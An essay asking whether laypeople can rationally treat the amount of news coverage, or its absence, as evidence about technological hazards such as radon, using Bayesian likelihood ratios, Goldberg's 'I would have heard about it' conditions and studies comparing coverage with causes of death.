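# Can Laypeople Rationally Treat News Coverage as Evidence About Technological Risk?

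## What would it mean for news coverage to be evidence of a risk?

People who are not experts learn about most dangers from the news. Few of them have seen a dam burst or a reactor fail, and even fewer could estimate from technical papers how likely either is. They commonly infer that something is very dangerous because it gets a lot of coverage, or that it is safe because it gets little. For example, a woman watches a week of reports about a plane crash, concludes that flying has become dangerous and drives to her sister's wedding instead. A man buying a house in Pennsylvania in 1983 has never come across a story about the air in basements, so he concludes that the air in this one is safe to breathe.

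Both treat the amount of news as a sign of something beyond the news. Whether they are entitled to do so is partly a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly one about what newsrooms choose to cover. The question matters most for technological hazards, which the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR, 2017) says include nuclear radiation, toxic wastes, dam failures and factory explosions. A new technology has only a short record of accidents, so a layperson has little other evidence of its risk.

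### Hazards, events and risks

News salience is how much attention the news gives a subject, as shown by the number, length and prominence of stories. "Loud" and "quiet" coverage mean coverage with high and low salience. The political scientists Barabas and Jerit (2009) measured something close to salience in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Media Coverage on Policy-Specific Knowledge*. They counted the stories that carried a given fact in the Associated Press, USA Today and CBS Evening News over six weeks, and noted which ones made the front page or ran before the first commercial break.

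A hazard is a thing or activity that can cause harm, such as a chemical, a virus or a reactor. A hazard event is a single occurrence in which a hazard causes or threatens harm, such as a spill or a crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of "risk", among them an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, and its probability. Here risk means the probability of a harm taken together with its size. This is close to the technical definition of risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity, which became influential with a 1975 study of reactor safety. By that definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 5,000 people is a risk of five expected deaths.

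Journalists write mostly about hazard events, while the traveller and the house buyer want to know about risks. Singer and Endreny (1994) made this point in *Reporting on Risk*, after collecting 3,828 hazard stories from American media in 1960 and 1984. The stories typically reported how many people died and how many houses were destroyed in a particular event, such as a flood or plane crash, but seldom gave the probability of it happening again.

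The gap is widest for hazards that kill without producing events to report. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from soil and rock. It has no colour or smell, and illness may take years to appear, according to *Radon and Your Health* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Health Risk of Radon*, attributes about 21,000 American lung cancer deaths a year to it, with an uncertainty range of 8,000 to 45,000. The central estimate is nearly 58 deaths a day. A train crash that killed 58 people would lead the national news, but radon deaths happen one at a time, years after the exposure, with no accident to film.

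Scientists recognised radon as a danger to miners in 1879 and established the link to cancer in the 1950s and 1960s. Yet indoor radon made no headlines until 1984, as The Washington Post recounted in *Nuclear-plant alarms started concern*. That year Stanley Watras, an engineer at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, kept setting off the radiation monitors. He set them off on his way in, Time reported in *The Colorless, Odorless Killer*, so the plant could not be the source. The source was his house, where the air held about 2,700 picocuries of radon per litre, while the EPA tells people to fix their homes at 4. The rock under Pennsylvania and the risk it posed had not changed in 1984, but reporters now had an event to cover. Within two years coverage was already slipping, according to the EPA's booklet *Explaining Environmental Risk* (1986). The discovery, the first record reading and the new radon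 law were all old news by then, and there was no "radon industry" to fight back and keep a conflict going.

A latent risk is one that has so far produced few or no harmful events, so there may be no deaths to count. The Cascadia Subduction Zone, a fault off the Pacific coast of North America, has not produced an earthquake since 1700, according to the State of Oregon's *Cascadia Subduction Zone*. Geologists can still estimate the danger from the timing of earlier earthquakes. The US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Probabilities and Hazards in the U.S. Pacific Northwest* puts the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 9 there in the next fifty years at 10 to 15 percent. A 2022 federal planning exercise, described in BBC Science Focus's *A 100 ft 'mega tsunami' could hit the US at any moment*, projected 5,800 deaths from a great Cascadia earthquake and another 8,000 from the tsunami. Multiplying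 the probability by the projected deaths gives, very roughly, 1,400 to 2,100 expected deaths over the fifty years, or 28 to 41 a year, whereas an estimate based on the fault's recent death toll would be zero.

### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it makes the claim more probable than it was before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) shows that this comes to the same thing as a comparison which is often easier to make: the observation must be more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Dividing the first of those probabilities by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives its effect on belief. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

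posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The encyclopedia illustrates this with American death rates. Of about 275 million Americans alive on the first day of 2000, some 2.4 million died during the year, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died were about 1 to 114. People aged 75 or older made up 57 percent of those who died but only 5.6 percent of those who lived, so learning that the person was in this age group gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Multiplying the prior odds by 10 gives posterior odds of about 1 to 11, or a probability of 8 percent. Strong evidence can therefore leave a claim improbable if its prior odds were low enough, and in this example the person probably survived the year.

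Suppose instead that we learn the person was born on a Tuesday. People born on a Tuesday are presumably as common among the dead as among the living, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 114. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for or against the claim, however striking it may be. An observation with a ratio below 1 is evidence against the claim.

A week of crash stories is very probable if flying has become dangerous, but the woman avoiding her flight also has to ask how probable it would be if flying were as safe as ever. Any airliner crash would lead to such a week, so the stories by themselves do little to distinguish the two possibilities. The crash itself is slight evidence of danger, because crashes happen more often when flying is more dangerous. But she learned of the crash on the first evening, and whether later reports are evidence for her depends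 on what she already believes. Once she knew about the crash, six more days of reports were to be expected whether or not flying had become dangerous.

The arithmetic also means that anyone who treats loud coverage as evidence of danger must treat its absence as at least slight evidence of safety. If loud coverage is more probable when a hazard is serious, its absence is less probable when the hazard is serious. The two inferences can differ enormously in strength, however. If news organisations overlook most serious hazards and nearly all trivial ones, a burst of coverage is a strong sign of danger, but quiet is hardly any sign of safety.

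### Correlation, influence and entitlement

Disputes about news and risk tend to run three questions together:

1. Does the amount of coverage correlate with the size of the risk?
2. Does the amount of coverage in fact sway people's beliefs about the risk?
3. May a reader who knows how news is made use the amount of coverage as evidence?

The amount of news coverage can be good evidence of how big something is. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, the psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) studied coverage of cities rather than risks. They took the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and counted the Chicago Tribune articles that mentioned each one between 1985 and 1997. The number of articles correlated with the city's population at 0.70, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. For American cities in the German newspaper Die Zeit, the correlation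 was 0.72.

Not having heard of something can also be informative. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked a small group of Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans chose San Diego, which was the correct answer at the time. The Germans had all heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio, and they based their guesses on that.

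It would be rash to assume that this result also holds for hazards. A larger city has more firms, crimes, concerts and elections, and each of these can become a story, so coverage grows with population. Deaths from radon do not become stories in the same way, and Singer and Endreny found essentially no relation between how often the media covered a hazard and how many people it killed.

The city study also tested 67 Chicago residents and found that their recognition of German cities correlated more strongly with the number of Tribune articles mentioning each city (0.79) than with its population (0.60). Essen and Dortmund are large, but the paper seldom mentioned them, and few people in Chicago knew their names. The evidence about risks is less clear. *How do people judge risks* found that media encounters played a negligible part in people's judgments, and that harm to people they knew mattered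 far more. Pachur (2024) makes a stronger claim in the subtitle of *The perception of dramatic risks*, "Biased media, but unbiased minds". If that is right, biased coverage need not mislead the public. Even people who followed coverage closely would not be misled if the amount of coverage matched the size of the risk.

What a reader can infer from coverage depends partly on what the reader knows about why the subject is in the news, so a correlation or an influence does not settle the question. Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe an advertising campaign for the clothing firm Benetton that paired its name with shocking pictures, such as a corpse in a pool of blood, and conveyed nothing about the clothes. By its creator's account, the campaign lifted Benetton's name recognition into the top five in the world. Well-known firms may well make better products on average, but a shopper who knows that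 the pictures made Benetton famous should give its fame a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of good clothes. Similarly, a reader who knows that a court case or an anniversary prompted this month's stories about a hazard should expect those stories whether the hazard is grave or slight.

### The amount of coverage and its content

The discussion so far has considered only the number of stories, but readers also learn from what the stories report. They can learn a great deal from this content even when the amount of coverage, meaning the number, length and placement of stories, is worthless as evidence. A single article giving the EPA's estimate of radon deaths, and the level at which to fix a house, would have helped the man in Pennsylvania more than any count of radon headlines.

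The amount of coverage still matters here, but for a different reason. Barabas and Jerit used 23 surveys that each asked respondents several factual questions about a recent policy event, and compared each person's answers about heavily covered facts with their answers about lightly covered ones. People were more likely to know a fact when more stories had reported it, when those stories were more prominent, and when both newspapers and television had carried it. This doesn't make the number of stories a sign that anything is dangerous or true. People learned from the facts reported, and more stories gave them more chances to come across those facts.

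The amount of coverage and its content can even support opposite conclusions about a risk. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission examined the first week of national coverage. According to the EPA's booklet, 60 percent of the passages with a clear slant were reassuring, yet few people remember that week as reassuring. The booklet also cites the sociologist Allan Mazur's finding that public fear of risky new technologies is proportional to the amount of coverage, not to its character. This seems to conflict with the evidence that the media hardly affect judgments of risk. Perhaps people judge familiar dangers by what has happened to their friends and relatives, but have no such experience to draw on when a technology is new.

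The content of news stories is also a flawed guide to risk. In 1985 newspaper editors in New Jersey submitted their best reporting on environmental risk for analysis, and only 17 percent of the paragraphs dealt directly with how dangerous anything was. Singer and Endreny compared news stories with the research reports behind them and found that two fifths of the stories contained at least one statement substantially different from the original. For instance, NBC News reported that 133 men in a study had suffered massive heart attacks while exercising, when only nine had. Still, a reader can check a claim like that against its source, or wait for someone else to check it.

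When the news doesn't cover a risk, there is no report to check. The man in Pennsylvania has seen no stories about dangerous basements and assumes he would have heard if they were dangerous. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls a belief that rests on this assumption a coverage-supported belief. The man's belief is only as good as the chance that he would have heard about the danger, and in 1983, a year before Stanley Watras set off the alarms, that chance was very small.

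## When is "I would have heard about it" a good reason?

The house buyer in Pennsylvania was relying on the thought "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Everyone relies on thoughts like this. Hardly anybody checks that the Eiffel Tower is still standing, and Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), treats that as sensible. If you haven't heard that the tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. Goldberg worked out the idea earlier, in the book *Relying on Others* (2010) and the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

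Both inferences are arguments from silence, which conclude that something hasn't happened or doesn't exist because nobody has reported it. They have the same form, so the reader's circumstances must be what makes one good and the other bad. Thousands of people look at the Eiffel Tower every day, and any of them could tell a reporter if it fell, whereas almost nobody was measuring the air in Pennsylvania basements in 1983.

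### Goldberg's five conditions

Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out the five conditions under which, according to Goldberg, a coverage-supported belief is reliable enough to count as knowledge:

1. Some person or organisation is disposed to report on matters of this kind.
2. That source reliably uncovers and publicises the relevant facts.
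3. The source has had enough time, given how soon the reader expects the news and how quickly the source could make the discovery.
4. The reader has not come across a report that the thing happened.
5. The reader would come across such a report if the source published one.

Victoria, who works in Manhattan, overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses the claim because she would have heard about it. The New York Times and other papers reliably find out about declarations of war and report them, and they would have the story online within an hour or so. Her internet connection works and she has seen no such story, so she knows there is no war.

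The house buyer has seen no stories, so he meets the fourth condition, and he may meet the fifth if he reads the paper every day. But he has no source that reliably uncovers dangerous air in houses. Waiting longer would not have helped much either if nobody was measuring the air.

Justified belief requires something different from knowledge. In Goldberg's account, as Bayruns García explains it, Victoria is justified if she is sensitive to the social conditions that make her sources likely to inform her, which roughly means that her expectations have to fit how the news organisations around her actually work. Suppose that, unknown to her, every paper she relies on was unable to publish for that one hour. She would still be justified in dismissing the rumour, but she would no longer know that it was false. If Canada really had declared war during the outage, she would be justified but wrong.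 So a disaster that surprises a newspaper reader does not prove that the reader was unreasonable the day before.

A reader can also be right without being justified. Bayruns García imagines Thomas, an eighteenth-century Philadelphian who hears that settlers have attacked a Native American village. He rejects the story because he hasn't seen it in the Pennsylvania Gazette, which he assumes would have carried it. The story happens to be false, but the Gazette seldom reports such attacks, so the lack of a report gives him no good reason to reject it. A house buyer who ignored radon in 1983 and happened to get a basement with little of it was in the same position.

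Another of Bayruns García's cases shows how coverage can fail at several points. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason. The claim is true, but he dismisses it because he hasn't read about it in the Detroit Free Press. Black residents know most about these stops, but a prejudiced reporter may not believe them, so the paper never investigates. Newspapers more willing to run the story have less money, fewer staff and poorer distribution, so Jim rarely sees them. A technological hazard could stay out of the news in a similar way if the first people to notice it were factory workers whom reporters didn't take seriously.

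### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Pedersen and Kallestrup, in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013), generalise Goldberg's account. They combine the first three conditions into one, which they call epistemic coverage, and apply it to any kind of source, including eyesight. Someone who opens a fridge, sees no milk and concludes there is none makes the same sort of inference as Victoria.

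Their main claim is that in a well-covered domain, for a high proportion of claims, a person has evidence for the claim through the source if and only if the claim is true. Surprisingly, it follows that where coverage is this good, a person who lacks enough evidence to believe something has enough evidence to believe the opposite. Suppose a reader has no evidence that the local bridge has fallen. If it had fallen, she would have such evidence, so it hasn't fallen. But "the bridge has not fallen" is then a true claim in the same domain, so she must have evidence for that too.

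That contradicts the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary, used the slogan about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, and Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think that he was not entitled to it. The slogan is a fair reply when nobody has searched, but not after a long and competent search.

The phrase "a high proportion" makes the argument risky when it is applied to hazards. A newspaper might cover 95 percent of what matters in its town, but the missing 5 percent will include most of what happens slowly and out of sight, as latent risks do. A reader who trusts the paper's overall record will therefore trust its silence too much on the subjects where its coverage is least reliable.

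Logicians have long called reasoning from a lack of evidence the argument from ignorance. Textbooks have listed it as a fallacy since John Locke, although scientists draw conclusions from negative results all the time. The psychologists Oaksford and Bayindir report experiments supporting a Bayesian explanation of this discrepancy, in which the strength of such arguments depends on the probabilities involved. *Arguing from Ignorance* names two conditions that make them rational, an extensive search and a "closed world" assumption, which means roughly that the records are complete, so anything missing from them is false. For example, we can conclude that there is no train at 3:15 if the railway timetable doesn't list one.

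These conditions matter when an official announces "no evidence" of harm. Cummings (2015) studied such statements about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, a cattle disease), genetically modified food and breast implants, and found that they serve as premises in arguments from ignorance, generally to discount a risk. A newspaper may report the statement accurately and prominently, but a reader can infer little from it until she learns whether anyone ran a study that could have found the harm.

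Douglas Walton, a theorist of argument, also defended some arguments from ignorance. He held that they can settle a question provisionally, once people have had a proper chance to argue about it, but remain open to challenge. Hundleby, in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (2021), argues that Goldberg's coverage is an extreme case of this, because it involves hardly any exchange of arguments. Victoria closes the question by considering what the newspapers would have printed, without asking her colleague where the story came from. Hundleby accepts that this can justify dismissing a surprising claim, but in Walton's framework it is a fallacy to treat such a presumption as conclusive proof.

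Hundleby also recounts an example, which Walton took from Brewka, that shows a logical gap in this reasoning. Men usually don't have beards, but it doesn't follow that someone with a beard is usually not a man. Similarly, "if this were dangerous, I would usually have heard" does not by itself imply "I haven't heard, so it usually isn't dangerous". The conclusion also depends on how probable the danger was to begin with. Suppose a reader has excellent grounds for being 99 percent sure of a danger, and a 90 percent chance of hearing about it if it is real. Hearing nothing should lower her confidence only to about 91 percent.

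### A simple model of silence and alarms

Goldberg's 2022 article lists what we assume when we rely on silence: that the facts are readily observable, that reporters are competent and would succeed in publishing, and that we would come across what they published. Each assumption can hold to a greater or lesser degree, so it is natural to give each a probability:

- d is the chance that someone detects the danger, if it is real.
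- r is the chance that the news reports it, once someone has detected it.
- x is the chance that the report reaches the reader, once it is out.

The chance of hearing about a real danger is then the product drx. The model also includes f, the chance of hearing an alarm when there is no danger. News organisations sometimes report things that haven't happened. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that Der Spiegel published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, while he was still alive.

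If the danger is real, the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − drx. If it is not real, the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − f. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio for silence, and the ratio for an alarm comes the same way:

silence: (1 − drx) / (1 − f)

alarm: drx / f

Bayes' rule then turns the prior odds into posterior odds. The two cases below use invented numbers and start from a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9.

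Suppose a neighbour who often repeats rumours tells you that the bridge in your town collapsed this morning, and by evening you have heard nothing more. If it had collapsed, it would have been hard to miss, local reporters would certainly have covered it, and you would almost certainly have found out. Now suppose you wonder whether a new industrial material causes a disease that develops slowly. If it did, researchers might not have noticed, journalists might not have thought it worth reporting, and you might not have seen the article.

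| | Bridge collapse | Latent technological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detected (d) | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Reported (r) | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| Reaches the reader (x) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Chance of hearing if real (drx) | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Chance of an alarm if not real (f) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Probability after silence | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 93 | 2 |
| Probability after an alarm | 91% | 18% |

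Silence in the news almost settles the question of the bridge, but it changes the probability of the latent risk by only half a percentage point, which is too little to notice. The chance of hearing about the latent risk is small because it is the product of three middling chances. Someone who considers these separately may not realize this, since none looks especially bad. They may think "scientists have a fair chance of spotting this, and the papers might well pick it up" and feel fairly sure they would have heard.

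An alarm about the latent risk is stronger evidence than silence, but it is still modest, because it nearly doubles the probability yet leaves the danger unlikely. The strength of an alarm depends heavily on f. If false alarms about materials of this kind were very rare, with f at 0.001, the same alarm would have a ratio of 100 and raise the probability from 10 to about 92 percent, even though the reader still had only a one-in-ten chance of hearing about a real danger. The strength of silence depends far less on f. With f at 0.001, silence would lower the probability from 10 to about 9.1 percent.

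Goldberg's condition about time mainly affects d. If the material causes the disease and researchers have a 10 percent chance of detecting it each year, the chance that they have found it is 41 percent after five years, 65 percent after ten and 96 percent after thirty. So a long silence is better evidence than a short one, provided that people keep looking and the harm has had time to appear. If the disease takes twenty years to develop, the first ten years of silence may provide almost no evidence. Time also has little effect on r and x. Even if detection were certain, silence could only lower the probability to 8.6 percent if r stayed at 0.4 and x at 0.5.

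Silence from ten newspapers is stronger evidence than silence from one only to the extent that they choose their stories independently. If each had an independent 40 percent chance of reporting a known danger, the chance that at least one would report it would be over 99 percent. But newspapers copy each other and buy stories from the same agencies. If all ten take their science news from one agency, and the agency has a 40 percent chance of running the story, the chance is still 40 percent, and silence from all ten is no more informative than silence from one.

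### How silence can point to danger

The ratio for silence rises above 1 whenever drx is smaller than f. Silence is then evidence that the danger is real.

Suppose the maker of the new material suppresses most genuine findings of harm, so that r falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The chance of hearing about a real danger is now 2.5 percent, while the chance of a false alarm is still 5 percent. Silence therefore raises the probability of danger slightly, from 10 to 10.2 percent, and an alarm lowers it to about 5 percent. On these assumptions, an alarm that gets through is more likely to come from a crank, because the company has a motive to pay complainants for their silence if its product is dangerous but can safely let cranks talk if it isn't.

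Silence becomes a sign of danger only if the suppression is selective. A censor who stops three quarters of all alarms, true and false, reduces drx and f in the same proportion. An alarm that gets past the censor still has a ratio of 2, and silence lowers the probability only from 10 to 9.9 percent, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence but not a sign of danger.

The model also leaves out lucky alarms, which are warnings given on bad grounds about a danger that happens to be real. If real dangers prompt lucky alarms as often as harmless things prompt false ones, the probability of danger from the original latent risk is 9.1 percent after silence instead of 9.5, and an alarm raises it to 24 percent instead of 18. Silence can then be evidence of danger only if someone is stopping the lucky alarms too. A company with something to hide might well do that, since it has reason to fear any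 investigation.

Even if suppression were complete, the absence of alarms would be only weak evidence of danger, because alarms about harmless things are rare anyway. With f at 5 percent, silence could raise the probability of danger from 10 to at most 10.5 percent. Silence is much stronger evidence when the reader had reason to expect a steady stream of ordinary publications. If harmless research would have a 95 percent chance of appearing in the journals, and secret research none, then finding no papers has a ratio of 20 and raises the probability from 10 to 69 percent. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov reasoned this way during the Second World War, when he noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals.

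### Does the conditional let people dismiss anything surprising?

A surprising claim is usually one the listener hasn't heard before. If that were reason enough to reject it, nobody could learn anything surprising from another person. Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend flatly denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it. The claim was true, but the decline had received relatively little news coverage.

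The friend had two pieces of evidence, the silence of the news and the word of an informed person, and he used only the silence. Suppose an informed person is ten times as likely to make such a claim if it is true as if it is false. If the two pieces of evidence are otherwise independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. For a claim that the news covers as well as it covers fallen bridges, the combined ratio is 10 × 0.07, or 0.7. A probability of 10 percent falls to about 7 percent, and the listener may dismiss the claim. For a claim that the news covers as poorly as it covers the latent risk, the combined ratio is about 9.5, and the probability rises from 10 percent to about 51 percent. So "I would have heard about it" justifies rejecting a surprising claim only where coverage is good enough for the news's silence to outweigh the word of the person making the claim.

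A bolder way to dismiss evidence of danger is to argue that if I know a technology is safe, any evidence that it is dangerous must be misleading, so I may as well ignore it. Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox and credit it to Saul Kripke. A common answer is that knowledge can be lost. Victoria knows in the morning that Canada has not declared war, partly because she has seen no report of it. If three newspapers announce the war in the afternoon, she no longer has that reason for her belief, and she can't use what she knew in the morning to dismiss the reports.

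Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends the conditional from facts to arguments. Laypeople constantly meet objections to what experts say, often in online videos, and cannot judge them. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi holds that laypeople are entitled to trust experts only if the experts visibly answer even bad objections. Levy replies that someone who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good answer from a bad one either. A variant of Goldberg's conditional protects the layperson instead: if that were a good objection, experts would have dealt with it by now. This holds if experts address objections that deserve it and change their minds when an objection is good enough, and if the public would hear about the change.

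All three links have to hold, so their chances multiply here too. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding, the whole chain has a 73 percent chance. If you thought an objection had a 10 percent chance of overturning expert opinion, hearing nothing about it then lowers that chance to about 3 percent. That reduction is useful but falls well short of refuting the objection.

Levy limits the principle to subjects of wide public interest. A video might claim that the accepted range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.45 to 3.98 degrees Celsius rather than 2.5 to 4. A viewer couldn't dismiss that by saying "I would have heard", because no newspaper would report so small a revision. The same goes for a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. But the principle covers the broad outlines of claims that are central to public policy, so Levy concludes that it protects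 us where it really matters.

That conclusion is too optimistic about latent risks. Radon mattered a great deal to people in Pennsylvania in 1983, but it was not a subject of wide public interest because nothing had yet happened to draw attention to it. Coverage itself partly creates public interest. A reader who trusts silence only about prominent risks will be protected on climate change, which people argue about constantly in public, but not on a future latent risk like radon.

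### Epistemic bubbles

So far x has been the chance that a published report reaches the reader. People can badly overestimate this chance because they don't notice the reports they miss. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, uses Goldberg's idea of coverage to define an epistemic bubble as a network of sources that covers the world inadequately because it leaves out relevant voices. A bubble can form without anyone intending it. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from professors of aesthetics who are intelligent, reliable and mainly interested in opera, ballet and avant-garde art. He would learn a lot about the New York art scene but might not find out that his country was sliding into fascism.

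Bubbles are hard to notice because the sources in them can all be trustworthy, as the professors in that example are. Before a reader draws a conclusion from her sources' silence, she needs to ask whether they would have mentioned the subject at all, as well as whether they tell the truth. People mostly choose their friends on social media because they like them, but then rely on them for news. Search engines and feeds also filter what people see, and users can't correct for filters they can't inspect.

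Nguyen distinguishes bubbles from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust everyone outside. In the model, a bubble lowers x, so alarms don't arrive. In an echo chamber, alarms may arrive, but members believe that outsiders raise them whether or not there is any danger. In effect, members set f for outside sources as high as drx, so every outside alarm has a ratio of 1. This explains Nguyen's observation that a bubble can burst when a member encounters the missing information, while an echo chamber may survive it or even grow stronger.

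### Can laypeople estimate any of this?

The obvious objection to the model is that laypeople don't know d, r or x. They can't tell how detectable a chemical's effects are, and few have seen an editor turn a story down. Readers who most need a warning that coverage is bad are also the least likely to have received one. Levy concedes something similar about the conditional in general. People who use it may be unable to tell whether they are dismissing bad objections to good science or good objections to bad science.

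The objection is not decisive, because a reader without exact figures can still get some way with one rough figure. The product drx can never be larger than the smallest of its three factors, so if any one of them is at most one in five, silence cannot bring a 10 percent probability below about 8 percent. The house buyer could have used this limit without knowing anything about radon. He could have asked who would have found an invisible, odourless poison in the houses on his street if there were one. Since the answer was probably nobody, he did not need to estimate the other two factors.

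Trusting silence takes much more, because lowering a probability from 10 percent to 1 percent requires a drx of about 0.91, so the three factors must average about 0.97. Laypeople can recognise many such cases too. They know from long experience that bridge collapses, declarations of war and airliner crashes are impossible to miss and always make the news. They have no comparable experience with slow poisons, because they would not have noticed the cases the news missed.

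When a reader can't decide whether coverage of a subject is good or useless, she can average her chances of hearing about a real danger in the two cases. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she has a 90 percent chance of hearing and that she has no chance. Her overall chance is 45 percent, and with f at 5 percent, silence lowers her probability of danger from 10 percent to about 6. If she thinks there is a one-half probability that coverage is useless, no amount of silence, even decades of it, should reduce the odds of danger by more than about half.

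She can also raise x, the only factor under her control, by searching for reports of harm for ten minutes. If she finds none, x is close to 1 and the remaining doubt is about d and r. For the latent risk in the table, a fruitless search would raise drx from 0.10 to 0.20 and leave her at 8.6 percent, so it would not reassure her much. But the search might also turn up a report, which she could then read instead of reasoning from silence.

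## Do the most-covered hazards do the most harm?

A reader who searches the news for reports of harm may find hundreds. Whether those reports should worry her depends on whether dangerous hazards get more coverage than fairly harmless ones. Researchers have been testing this since the 1970s, mostly by comparing the number of stories about each hazard with the number of people it killed.

### Counting stories and deaths

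In *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025), Ritchie, Acisu and Mathieu compared news coverage with causes of death in the United States in 2023. They took the twelve leading causes of death and added homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism because the media cover these heavily. The fifteen causes accounted for 76 percent of American deaths that year. They then counted articles about each cause in the New York Times, in the Washington Post and on the Fox News website.

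Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of these deaths and got 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, although homicide caused less than 1 percent of the deaths and terrorism killed 16 people. The two shares were much closer for accidents, which caused 7.8 percent of the deaths and got 9.7 percent of the coverage in the Times.

Fox News and the Times have very different politics, but they divided their attention among causes of death in much the same way. Fox mentioned homicide a little more and the Times mentioned terrorism a little more. So a reader who sees frequent coverage of homicide in both doesn't have two independent signs that it is a leading cause of death.

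Isch makes a similar comparison over a much longer period in *Death in the news*. He collected monthly American death counts for fourteen risks from 1999 to 2020, along with articles from several major news outlets. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, put the number of articles at 823,406. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for about every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. A death by homicide got roughly a hundred times as many articles as a death from heart disease. Across the fourteen risks, Isch found no connection between the number of deaths and the amount of coverage.

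He also checked whether a risk gets more coverage at times when it kills more people, and found that it does, but only slightly. Changes in deaths accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in coverage, which for a single predictor means a correlation of about 0.14. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease followed a similar trend to deaths from it, while coverage of cancer was unrelated to cancer deaths. The low figure is weaker evidence of poor coverage than it seems, because deaths from most chronic diseases change slowly, so there is little change for coverage to reflect.

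Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published the basic finding in 1979. They examined 1975 issues of two newspapers, the Register-Guard and the Standard-Times, over six months. According to *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020), they recorded the number of articles, the number of deaths reported and the page area the text took up. According to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but there were about three times as many articles about homicide. Homicide therefore got about 3,000 times as many articles per death as disease. The homicide articles were also more than twice as long.

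Later studies used other lists of causes and found much the same. *Relative risk in the news media* (Frost, Frank and Maibach, 1997) found that tobacco got 23 percent of the text it would have had if print media covered causes in proportion to deaths. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) looked at the habits and exposures behind deaths. Tobacco was responsible for nearly 16 percent of American deaths in 2017 and motor vehicles for less than 1 percent, but motor vehicles had nearly six times as many media mentions. The correlation between the causes' ranking by deaths and their ranking by mentions in one large news database was −0.02. Although newspaper mentions were a good guide to the size of German cities, using them to judge which of two of these causes kills more people is about as accurate as tossing a coin.

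Bomlitz and Brezis (2008), in *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media*, even found that deadlier hazards got less coverage. Across six hazards in 2003, the correlation between media reports and the logarithm of deaths was −0.93. This figure deserves little weight because they chose the hazards themselves, and their list included severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and bioterrorism, which had been heavily covered, as well as smoking and physical inactivity, which hadn't. They acknowledge that this selection may have biased the result.

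None of these lists has much to do with technology. *Network Evening News Coverage of Environmental Risk* (Greenberg, Sachsman and colleagues, 1989) is more relevant because it covers only man-made environmental risks. The three big American networks ran 564 stories about these risks between January 1984 and February 1986, which took up 1.7 percent of their evening news time. The amount of coverage had little relation to the risk to public health.

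Singer and Endreny also found a substantial correlation between the number of stories about each hazard in 1960 and the number in 1984. Random noise in the news would not have produced this correlation, so the mismatch they found between coverage and deaths seems to reflect editors' lasting preferences for covering some hazards over others.

### Did terrorism really get 18,000 times its share?

Our World in Data also divided each cause's share of New York Times coverage by its share of deaths. The result was 43 for homicide and over 18,000 for terrorism, though the terrorism figure is misleading.

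Acisu (2025) describes the searches in a companion document with the same title. An article counted towards terrorism if it contained a term such as "terrorist", "extremism", "hostage" or "car bomb" and also repeated or combined related words. Articles could be about any country, and Acisu deliberately included those about terrorism in conflicts because they still make readers aware of the danger. But the calculation includes only deaths in the United States. A good part of the year's terrorism coverage was probably about Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, when it took hostages.

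The 16 deaths were about 0.0007 percent of the deaths in the study, so the ratio implies that terrorism got about 12 percent of the Times's coverage. If only a tenth of those articles concerned terrorism in the United States, the ratio would fall to about 1,800. The ratio also depends heavily on the year. If terrorism had killed nearly 3,000 people in 2023, as the attacks of September 11 did in 2001, the same coverage would have given a ratio of about 100.

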